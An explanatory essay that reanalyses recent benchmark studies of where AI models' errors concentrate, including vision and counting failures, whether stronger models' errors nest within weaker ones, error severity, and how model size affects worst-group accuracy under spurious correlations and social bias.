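The simplest way to measure how much a model's errors concentrate in one kind of question is to divide that kind's share of the errors by its share of the questions. If counting questions make up 5% of a test and 10% of a model's errors, the result is 2. Dividing the model's error rate on counting questions by its overall error rate gives the same number.

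Researchers often call AI models' abilities "jagged", meaning that a model can solve research problems and still fail at something most people find trivial. The word can cover three claims: that a model's errors cluster in certain kinds of question, that errors cluster more in stronger models than in weaker ones, and that all strong models' errors cluster in the same kinds of question. The first is true of nearly every model, since some questions are always harder than others. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others.

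### Easy questions that strong models still miss

*Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four that test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times.

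The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, which takes sixteen right answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable because one wrong answer in sixteen fails a whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of being right on each answer, independently of the others, it would pass only 70% of families. It did much better because it failed about 2% of the questions on almost every attempt and was nearly always right on the rest. Most other models were less predictable. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions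 that it failed only sometimes.

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. A second AI judge put the visual share at 72%. In 40% of the cases that the judge examined, the answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Slips in simple text procedures came mostly from the smallest models. In about a third of those slips, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different one, much as in the first-event failure.

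The 73% figure is less informative about strong models than it looks. Questions with a picture make up 58% of the test, so a model equally likely to get any question wrong would make about 58% of its errors on them. The figure also pools all 18 models, and weak models make most of the mistakes. The two weakest gave a third of the wrong answers, and the five best gave 9%.

On the original question of each family, the 18 models averaged 98% in mathematics and symbol manipulation but 83% in vision. The test can't show how often models fail on everyday questions, or how many everyday failures involve pictures, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a small panel of models, most of them released in the first half of 2026, had got it wrong. But it can show which of the panel's failures later models have overcome, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers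 had finished collecting questions.

The order of difficulty is reversed for people. Volunteers working without tools scored 76% in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 84% in vision on the full set of 315 candidate questions, which included those the researchers later removed because people often missed them. Across finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so what people find easy is a poor guide to where these models will fail.

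### Vision's share of the failures in weaker and stronger models

The table below shows how often eight of the models failed a family, meaning at least one of the sixteen answers was wrong or missing. Vision makes up 37.5% of the families. The last column comes from multiplying each category's failure rate by its number of families.

| Model | Families failed, all | Families failed, vision | Families failed, mathematics and symbols | Vision's share of the failures |
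|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7.6% | 9.8% | 1.7% | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14.2% | 22.7% | 2.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 19.5% | 30.1% | 2.5% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.3% | 37.6% | 16.7% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.0% | 48.5% | 24.8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 55.3% | 70.8% | 30.4% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4% | 78.7% | 70.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81.4% | 95.9% | 53.5% | 44% |

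For every model, vision makes up a larger share of the failed families than of all families. Its share of failures averaged 56% for the five best of the 18 models and 46% for the five worst. That difference may not reflect a real trend, because vision's share can't be as high for a model that fails most families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 81.4% of the families, so vision would have accounted for only 46% of its failures even if it had failed every vision family. At the top of the ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra has a lower share than the four models just below it, though that comparison is based on about five failed vision families.

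The researchers also ran all 18 models at a low reasoning setting, which allows a cleaner comparison because only the amount of reasoning changes. Vision questions made up 39% of failures on average at the low setting, about the same as their share of the test. At the highest setting they made up 52%, and their share rose for all 18 models. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning cut the failure rate in mathematics and symbols from 45% to 2.5%, but in vision only from 33% to 30%. Vision's share of its failures rose from 34% to 58%.

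This is good evidence that letting a model reason for longer concentrates its errors in certain kinds of content, at least on a test like this one, mostly by removing errors elsewhere. Althoubi found that reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers to a single question more alike, so it seems to strengthen both patterns while reducing the number of mistakes.

The clusters are broad, however. The four questions in a family all test the same skill, but in 61% to 85% of the families where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. A user who knows that a model is weak at counting therefore knows that its counts are risky, but can't predict which ones will be wrong.

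### Questions that every model misses

Within a family of questions, different models tend to fail the same one. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed question accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Together, the 18 models failed 78 of their 108 attempts at it, but only 11 attempts at the other three questions combined.

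A wrong official answer would produce the same result. The researchers had checked this family by hand and had already discarded 115 of 251 families because of ambiguous wording, wrong official answers or similar faults. This checking is a reason to trust the questions they kept, but the number discarded is also a sign that even easy questions are hard to write without flaws.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared weaknesses on a larger scale. It has 2,876 questions about pictures, sorted into 21 abilities such as counting, tracing a line and reading characters. Three people had to answer each question correctly before it could enter the test. Eight models then each had three attempts at every question and needed only one right answer. Even so, the best model, GPT-6-Astra, solved only 65.6% of the questions, and the weakest, GLM-4.6V, 24.0%.

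Counting was by far the hardest ability, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. The following table shows each model's failure rate on counting divided by its overall failure rate.

| Model | Overall failure rate | Failure rate on counting | Counting ÷ overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 76.0% | 95.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking | 67.6% | 91.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 62.8% | 89.3% | 1.4 |
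| Kimi K2.6 | 57.8% | 87.0% | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.8% | 84.7% | 1.6 |
| Seed-Evolving | 41.6% | 74.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 36.1% | 77.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 34.4% | 72.5% | 2.1 |

Counting accounts for a larger share of the better models' failures. The gap also widens, from 19 points for the weakest model to 38 for the strongest. As with the vision families, part of this is arithmetic, since GLM-4.6V's ratio could not have exceeded 1.3. But arithmetic does not explain why the better models improved more slowly at counting than at everything else.

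In an earlier round of testing, with a slightly different set of models, all eight models failed 16.0% of the questions on all three attempts. The share was 61.8% for counting questions and 37.2% for questions that involved reading text in a picture. The models didn't always give the same wrong answer to these questions, though. In one, they had to count the rings in a picture that matched the colour of a marked ring. The right answer is 106. Four of the leading models gave totals between 16 and 171, and three of them gave a different total each time. Another picture contains a speech bubble with the misspelt word "cirto". All four models read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all twelve attempts. Comparing the models' answers would have exposed the counting errors but not the misreading.

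Su and colleagues had removed questions that were too easy for the models, so the high rate of shared failure is partly a result of that selection. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead drew 96 questions at random from each of ten existing sets of questions about pictures, reduced each to two options, and gave all 960 to people and to 20 models.

Kang and colleagues then looked at 518 questions that people had answered correctly after reading the question first and viewing the picture for as long as they liked. Only two of these were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models. Individual models missed as many as 353 of the 960 questions, but their errors were spread over many different ones. Some of this spread is unsurprising, because the models range in ability from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 93.5%, to long-outdated models such as GPT-4.1. Still, if all strong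 models commonly missed the same easy questions, more than two of the 518 should have shown it.

The studies are compatible. A researcher who looks for easy questions that nearly every model gets wrong can collect hundreds, especially ones that involve counting, but such questions are rare in a random sample from older tests. So the claim that all strong models fail on the same questions is well supported for a few visual skills, but when a strong model gets a typical easy question wrong, at least one other strong model would probably get it right.

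People's errors also follow patterns. Each model in Kang and colleagues' study was right on 32 to 71 questions that most people missed. For the strong models, three-quarters of these questions came from three sets of large or detailed pictures, where the relevant object may have been too small to make out on a participant's screen.

### Larger cases in a logic test

The concentration in vision and counting grows, or seems to grow, as models improve. In one case from *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a recent test of logical reasoning in Chinese, errors become less concentrated. Students who had taken logic courses wrote short puzzles, and AI agents rewrote them into much harder ones, with more branches and more misleading details. Two other agents translated each finished puzzle into a formal model, and software computed the answers. The main part of the test has 195 puzzles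 with 922 sub-questions.

Many of the sub-questions ask the model to list or count every possibility that the rules allow. One might expect more errors on questions with many possibilities, since there is more to keep track of. Zhang and colleagues compared the error rates on large and small questions, calling a question large if its answer had more than 6 listed cases or a count above 12.

| Model | Puzzles with every sub-question right | Error rate on large questions ÷ small questions |
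|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | about 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 2.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 1.9 |

Most of the weaker models err more often on the large questions, but the two leaders err less often on them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the leaders stay accurate as the number of possibilities grows. That would explain a ratio near 1, but not one well below it. Perhaps the questions with short answers contain more traps, and the weaker models fall into them too, but their trouble with long lists hides the effect.

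Even the leading models do poorly once the puzzles are large enough. On a harder set of 100 puzzles with far more possibilities, no model got more than 16% right without tools. The errors may therefore still gather in large puzzles, but at larger sizes than before.

At a coarser level, all seven models erred most often by leaving out valid cases or including invalid ones. An AI judge attributed 50% to 64% of each model's errors to these mistakes, and only 12% to 26% to misreading a rule. Whether this means the errors are concentrated depends on how many sub-questions ask for a list or a count. Six of the models left out valid cases at least 2.4 times as often as they included invalid ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the two mistakes about equally often, so its errors were less one-sided in this respect than those of the weaker models.

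A table of error types would show that strong and weak models both have trouble with enumeration. But in this test the weaker models missed mainly the long enumeration questions and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so the weaker models' results are a poor guide to which ones it will miss.

### More tempting wrong answers

Errors can also gather on certain wrong answers. Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, asked 14 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters to match short stories with proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. In one Japanese item, a mathematics teacher scans the exam papers twice for misprints before handing them out. The right proverb is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing". The wrong options are a proverb from the same theme, an unrelated one, and a near match, "Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell", which belongs to another theme but has a similar meaning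 as measured by a language model's numerical representation of the text. Seven models got the item wrong, and four of them chose the near match.

A model that doesn't understand the question at all should choose the near match no more often than the unrelated proverb. This was the case for the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, on the Arabic items. The larger Gemma 3 27B made fewer and more predictable errors. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 70.1%, and the larger model's error rate was 16.2 percentage points higher for near matches than for unrelated proverbs.

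Errors do become more patterned with capability here, but the comparison starts from a model that could hardly do the task. Gemma 3 270M chose option D 89.6% of the time, whatever the question. Any model that begins to understand a question will rule out the least plausible options first, so its remaining errors will fall on the plausible ones. In Amharic, where even the best model scored only 41.3%, errors were spread about evenly across the three wrong options. The results show that a pattern appears when models go from guessing to partial understanding, but not whether it gets stronger between a good model and an excellent one.

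Haj Ahmed and Grissom also report that models which miss an item tend to choose the same wrong option. On the Arabic items, the most popular wrong option drew an average of 65% of the wrong answers, which they compare with 33% for an even spread. That baseline is too low, because the most popular option tends to get more than a third of the wrong answers by chance. If six of the 14 models err, about the average here, and each picks a wrong option at random, the most popular one still gets 54% on average. The models do converge, but much less than the comparison with 33% suggests.

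### Recurring failures in unfamiliar games

Errors can also take the same form across many kinds of question, such as answering a familiar problem instead of the one given. The clearest descriptions come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, studied 160 recorded games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning.

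In the most common failure, a model identified what individual actions did but never combined those observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that copying the target picture required lining up the container before pouring.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and planned accordingly. At other times the models mistook a game for Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

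When a model completed a level, it didn't check why its approach had worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game working on the theory that a click would teleport its character. The game was actually about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was so simple that the wrong theory happened to work. Opus kept using the theory in the second level and never recovered.

Even so, the two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory early and stick to it, whereas GPT-5.5 often came up with the right idea among several others but didn't act on it.

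At the time of the analysis, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the test and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, while at least two untrained people had solved each of the 135 environments. Those scores date from spring 2026 and don't represent the current state of the art, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since. A model that scores under 1% fails nearly everywhere, so the three descriptions explain how it fails in general rather than which errors remain once a model mostly succeeds. As The Decoder reports it, the foundation's account also gives no count of how often each failure occurred.

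Models that succeed most of the time do sometimes mistake something unfamiliar for something familiar. Examples include giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle, which accounts for some of the 8% in *Humanity's First Exam*, and reading "cirto" as "Grito". This kind of error is hard to find by sorting questions into subjects, because it can occur wherever a question looks like a well-known one but isn't.

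### Whether a stronger model's errors are a subset of a weaker model's

A stronger model could fix some of the weaker model's mistakes and make no new ones, so that its errors would be a subset of the weaker model's. Anyone replacing an old model with a new one would want this, because nothing that used to work would stop working.

Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, tested this with very small networks that sort pictures into 100 classes, such as leopards, maple trees and boys. They trained networks of different sizes from scratch, five times each. The smallest, with about 22,000 parameters, got 58.3% of the 10,000 test pictures wrong. The largest of the same design, with 4.7 million, got 24.7% wrong. The overlap between their errors is

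overlap = pictures both networks get wrong ÷ pictures at least one gets wrong

It was 0.35. Alnemari and colleagues describe this as a change in the identity of 65% of the errors and warn that a large network's mistakes don't predict those of a smaller version.

An overlap of 0.35 is less striking than it sounds, because the small network makes more than twice as many errors as the large one. Even if the small network got every picture wrong that the large one did, the overlap would be only 0.42. If the two erred independently, it would be 0.21. At 0.35, both networks got about 2,150 pictures wrong, the small one alone got 3,680 wrong, and the large one alone got 320 wrong. The small network therefore also got wrong about 87% of the pictures that the large one did.

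Some of the remaining 13% is probably due to chance. When Alnemari and colleagues retrained the smallest network from a different random starting point, the two versions shared about 83% of their errors (an overlap of 0.70). The results are therefore closer to near-complete nesting than to wholesale change. But 320 new errors in 10,000 pictures could still matter to someone whose product depended on getting those pictures right.

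The warning about predicting a small network's failures from a large one's is sound, because the large network's errors include only about 37% of the small one's. Nesting is therefore much more helpful to someone moving to a stronger model than to someone moving to a cheaper one.

The study also shows that the concentration of errors changes with network size. On the five hardest classes, the error rate fell from 89.8% in the smallest network to 47.4% in the largest, and on the five easiest it fell from 21.7% to 6.0%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 68 points to 41, but their ratio rose from 4.1 to 7.9. Alnemari and colleagues stress that larger networks treat the classes more evenly, which is true of the gap in accuracy but not of the ratio of error rates.

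These networks are much smaller than language models and perform only one task. HumanSightBench shows that nesting fails for large models. If GPT-6-Astra failed only on questions that Qwen-3.8-Max also failed, it would do at least as well on every kind of question. GPT-6-Astra has a slightly higher overall score (65.6% against 63.9%), but it solved 53.9% of the character-recognition questions, while Qwen-3.8-Max solved 66.9%. So on at least 13 of every 100 character-recognition questions, GPT-6-Astra failed in all three attempts and Qwen-3.8-Max succeeded. The two models come from different companies and received the pictures in different sizes, which may explain some of this. A new version of the same model might keep more of the old one's abilities.

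### Frequent errors and serious errors

An error's seriousness has little to do with whether it belongs to a pattern. One model might miscount by one in every crowded picture, which is a regular error but often harmless. Another might invent a court ruling once in ten thousand answers, on no particular subject, and that could do real harm. Error rates and measures of how errors cluster both count each wrong answer once, however serious it is.

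Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried to measure severity separately. He asked 21 open models 10,000 factual questions in eight fields and had other AI models rate each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). He then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, in which small events far outnumber large ones:

log₁₀(number of errors at least as severe as *m*) = *a* − *b* × *m*

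Two models with the same error rate can differ a good deal in how bad their worst errors are. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but *b*, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they become more serious, was 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that serious falls to about 22% of its previous level for DeepSeek-V3.2 and to about 8% for Ministral-14B.

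Using the AI ratings, Wang found that 31 of 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of *b*. His headline figure is 85 pairs, based on human ratings, but people rated only about 35 answers from each of 15 models, so the smaller figure is safer. Even 31 depends on the rating scale, since merging some of its nine levels changed the ranking of the models considerably.

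Wang also compared model size with *b* among 14 models that use all their parameters for every word. The direction of the relationship depended on the cutoff, the lowest severity included in the calculation. His method chose a separate cutoff for each model, according to where the formula fitted best. With those cutoffs, larger models had lower values of *b* (a correlation of −0.56), which would mean that a higher proportion of their errors are very serious. When he used the same cutoff for every model, the correlation was +0.84 at a cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5, which would mean that larger models' errors are milder on the whole.

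Wang thinks both results are real and describe different parts of the scale. That is possible, but when he controlled for the models' error rates, the negative correlation shrank to −0.20, which could easily be chance. The study supports reporting severity alongside the error rate, but it isn't firm evidence that a larger model's remaining errors are worse.

The subjects with the most serious errors also differed from model to model. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement across models on which fields had the worst errors was only 0.11. On average, errors in finance were among the most serious and errors in law were the mildest, which was not what Wang had expected when he designed the test.

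## Which groups of people the remaining errors fall on

An average error rate can hide higher error rates for some groups of people, just as it can for some kinds of question. Researchers can test a single model to find out whether it makes more mistakes for some people than for others. But to find out whether that inequality grows as models become more capable, they have to compare weaker and stronger models on the same groups, preferably changing nothing else. Many well-known findings of unequal errors come from tests that can't show whether the inequality grows with capability.

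### How a shortcut fails a minority

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In the usual example, researchers train a network to tell whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, have blond hair. Far more of the blond people are women than men, so the network can predict hair colour partly from gender. If it does, it will do well on blond women and dark-haired men but badly on blond men.

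Waterbirds is a similar test without people. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, so the network can judge by the background and get waterbirds on land wrong. Both tests have four groups, one for each combination of the right answer and the misleading feature, and researchers report the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate of any group.

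Shortcuts like these can do serious harm. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier finding that networks used to detect collapsed lungs in chest images had learned to rely on the chest drain, a device for treating the condition. The networks therefore performed poorly on patients who had not yet been treated.

### Larger networks that memorise the exceptions

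In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger networks rely more on shortcuts. They trained one kind of image network from scratch on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96, where a wider network has more parameters in each layer. They weighted the training examples so that each of the four groups counted equally, regardless of size.

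The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, but this rose above 60% in networks wide enough to get every training example right. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed the pictures through a fixed, pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, varying the classifier's size. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a fairly small classifier. Among classifiers large enough to fit all the training examples, the lowest was 42.4%. On both tests, the average error fell as size increased, so the worst group fell further behind the average, measured by either the difference between the two error rates or their ratio.

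The smallest networks couldn't fit every training example. Because the weighting penalised mistakes on blond men heavily, these networks had to learn something about hair that also worked for blond men. A large network can get every training example right by using the shortcut for the majority and memorising the exceptions one by one. The weighting then has little effect, because no training mistakes remain to penalise, and memorising the blond men in the training set doesn't help the network classify new ones.

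Sagawa and colleagues argue that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires less memorising, and their simulation shows why that can favour the shortcut. The shortcut pointed to the right answer in 2,700 of the 3,000 training examples and the wrong answer in the other 300. The genuine features always reflected the right answer but were very noisy. The simulation's noise level implies that even the best rule using only the genuine features would be wrong about 16% of the time, or on roughly 480 examples. Relying on the shortcut therefore leaves about 300 examples to memorise, compared with about 480 for the genuine features.

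In this simulation, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues made the shortcut right only half the time, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. The same arithmetic explains this, because the shortcut would then leave 1,500 exceptions to memorise. Larger models also did best when the shortcut features contained only noise. So greater size raised worst-group error only when the exceptions were rare and the shortcut was easier to read than the real evidence.

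One remedy was to discard most of the majority examples so that the exceptions made up a larger share of the training data. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small network trained on all of it, both on average and for the group with the highest error rate.

### Why a later study found no harm

Pham and colleagues pointed out that developers often don't know which group each training example belongs to, so they can't weight the groups equally. Pham and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. They tested several families of image networks and the language model BERT, varied width and depth, and started some networks from scratch and others from pretrained versions.

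Larger networks did not have higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language test, but showed no clear difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

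The two studies are consistent. Sagawa and colleagues also found that ordinary training gives a high worst-group error at any model size. When Pham and colleagues reran the Waterbirds classifier experiment without weighting, the worst-group error fell as the classifier grew but then levelled off near 50%, nearly twice the 26.6% that a small classifier had reached with weighting. Larger classifiers do no worse on the worst group partly because ordinary training already does badly on it. If the average error falls while the worst-group error stays the same, the errors still become more concentrated in that group.

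*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) identified another difference between the setups. In CelebA, people without blond hair outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1. A developer can balance these two classes without knowing anyone's gender, for instance by discarding some of the larger class or showing the network the smaller class more often. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, balancing the classes in several ways.

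With a suitable method of balancing the classes in the training data, larger models were usually more accurate on the group they classified worst. Accuracy on that group rose by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all the training data and by up to 40 points among those that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did about the same or worse on that group. The right method depended on the dataset. Discarding examples from the larger class helped on CelebA, where the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. It did harm on Waterbirds because it removed most of the few landbirds photographed against water.

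| Study | Starting point | Training | Worst group as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | From scratch, or fixed features | Groups weighted equally | Much worse |
| Pham and colleagues | From scratch | Ordinary | Little change |
| Pham and colleagues | Pretrained | Ordinary | Better or unchanged |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained | Classes suitably balanced | Usually better |
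| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained | Classes unbalanced or badly balanced | Unchanged or worse |

Increasing a model's size therefore does not consistently help or hurt the group with the highest error rate. The harm is clearest in networks that are trained from scratch and can memorise their whole training set. Most current AI systems are extensively pretrained, so the more favourable results are a better guide to them, though all of these networks are tiny by current standards.

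### The same question in language models

In MultiNLI, one of two language tests used by LaBonte and colleagues, a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation, so a model can use a word like "not" as a shortcut. None of the BERT models fitted all the training data, and the larger ones did much better on the group with the lowest accuracy.

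The other test, CivilComments, bears more directly on unequal treatment. A model must judge whether an online comment is toxic, and toxic comments are more likely to mention a group such as women, Muslims or Black people. A model can therefore learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. LaBonte and colleagues saw the worst effects of scaling on this test when they used no balancing or the wrong kind. Even with suitable balancing, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit all the training data.

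*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested much larger models, Llama versions with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, by planting misleading cues in their fine-tuning data. The following accuracies are for one instruction-following task with the stronger of two levels of misleading cue.

| Fine-tuning method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
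| Imitating example answers (SFT) | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| Learning from answers marked good or bad (KTO) | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |

The largest model was the least accurate with one method and the most accurate with another. These overall accuracies come from a single task and don't directly measure which groups of people the errors fall on. But they fit the earlier results, in which the way a model was trained mattered at least as much as its size.

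### Size and data in 194 image models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public models that match pictures with captions, with up to 3.6 billion parameters, without further training. Besides the CelebA hair-colour task, they used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which city cars usually appear on city streets beside objects such as traffic lights, and country cars usually appear in rural scenes beside objects such as cows. The hardest pictures show a car with both a background and an object typical of the other kind of car.

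Across all the models, the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition. The correlation between size and the worst group's accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Because the models also differed in other ways, Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. On average, the larger network was 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, but its accuracy on the worst group was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

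The average drop of 4.2 points could easily be chance. The individual differences ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, with 12 gains, 13 losses and one tie. Their standard deviation is about 24 points, and the comparisons overlap, since a model family with four sizes supplies six of them. The comparisons do show that a larger model's better overall score doesn't guarantee better accuracy on the worst group. Two models that each scored about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

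The UrbanCars results fit the shortcut explanation. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on pictures where both the background and the other object suited the car, but at only 0.16 where both were misleading. Larger models seem to be better mainly at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy about equally in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

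Better data selection also seemed to help. Models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion picture-caption pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to filtering alone, but the two sets of models also differed in design.

But adding training data can also hurt the group on which a model performs worst. *When More is Less* (2023) added a second source of data when training disease-prediction models. Results for the worst group improved in some cases and deteriorated in many others. One could identify a case's hospital almost perfectly from a model's internal representation, while the model's accuracy at predicting the disease was only 70% to 80%. If one hospital treats more patients with a disease, a model can use the hospital as a shortcut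 for predicting it. Balancing the two sources often helped, but sometimes made results worse.

### Household objects in Europe and Africa

Comparing generations of models is less controlled but closer to what users experience when developers release a better model. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 image models, from older networks to the large ones of the time. They used two collections of photographs of everyday objects from around the world, many taken by the households themselves. In both collections, the models did best on pictures from Europe and worst on pictures from Africa.

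On the DollarStreet image collection, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy on the European pictures rose almost twice as fast as on the African ones. On the GeoDE collection, accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions. The ResNets, an older family of networks, had an average gap of 5.0 points on GeoDE, and the best-performing model from the newer CLIP family had a gap of 6.5 points.

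The tripling is partly due to low initial accuracy. A model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large gap, so the gap has to grow before it can shrink. The ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet, against 17.0 for the best CLIP model, so most of the increase must have come among the weakest models. A rising gap still matters to the people whose pictures are recognised less accurately. But these models only went from very poor to mediocre on these pictures, so the result can't show what happens as a good model becomes excellent.

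Richards and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer of one model on DollarStreet photographs as a remedy. The table gives their averages and gaps. The last three columns are estimates that assume the average lies halfway between the two regions' figures.

| Test and model | Average accuracy | Gap | Error, Europe | Error, Africa | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet, before | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 68% | 85% | 1.3 |
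| DollarStreet, after | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 20% | 26% | 1.3 |
| GeoDE, before | 65.4% | 4.9 points | 32% | 37% | 1.2 |
| GeoDE, after | 77.0% | 1.6 points | 22% | 24% | 1.1 |

On DollarStreet, retraining cut both the errors on the African pictures and the gap by more than two thirds, but the ratio hardly changed because errors fell by almost the same proportion in both groups. On GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, both the gap and the ratio fell. Adding parameters or training data had not clearly narrowed the disparity on either collection.

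### Stereotypes and learners' English in models of three sizes

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) studies how people's grammar mistakes affect a model's use of stereotypes. It tests three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, so the results can also be compared by size.

In WinoBias, the main test Marcuzzi and colleagues use, a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" is the housekeeper, although many people would picture a housekeeper as a woman. Each such sentence is paired with a version that uses the other pronoun and fits the stereotype. The team then added mistakes typical of people learning English, such as wrong prepositions, missing articles and misspellings, to both versions. In real learners' writing, mistakes affect about 10% to 20% of words. The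 error rates below are calculated from the accuracies the team reports for clean text and for text with mistakes at the 20% level.

| Model and text | Error when the stereotype fits | Error when it doesn't | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, clean | 9.3% | 29.3% | 20 points | 3.2 |
| 14 billion, clean | 4.7% | 16.1% | 11 points | 3.4 |
| 32 billion, clean | 3.3% | 10.0% | 7 points | 3.0 |
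| 7 billion, with mistakes | 12.2% | 35.3% | 23 points | 2.9 |
| 14 billion, with mistakes | 8.0% | 22.2% | 14 points | 2.8 |
| 32 billion, with mistakes | 6.2% | 16.7% | 10 points | 2.7 |

On clean text, the gap in error rates between answers that went against the stereotype and answers that fit it was a third as large for the largest model as for the smallest. Both error rates fell by roughly the same proportion, so the largest model still made errors about three times as often when the answer went against the stereotype.

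Learners' grammar mistakes widened the gap by about three points at every model size, even though larger models were better at the task overall. The ratio, however, fell in all five models, because errors on the easy sentences rose proportionally more. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that learners' mistakes strengthen the stereotype's influence, which is true of the gap but not of the ratio.

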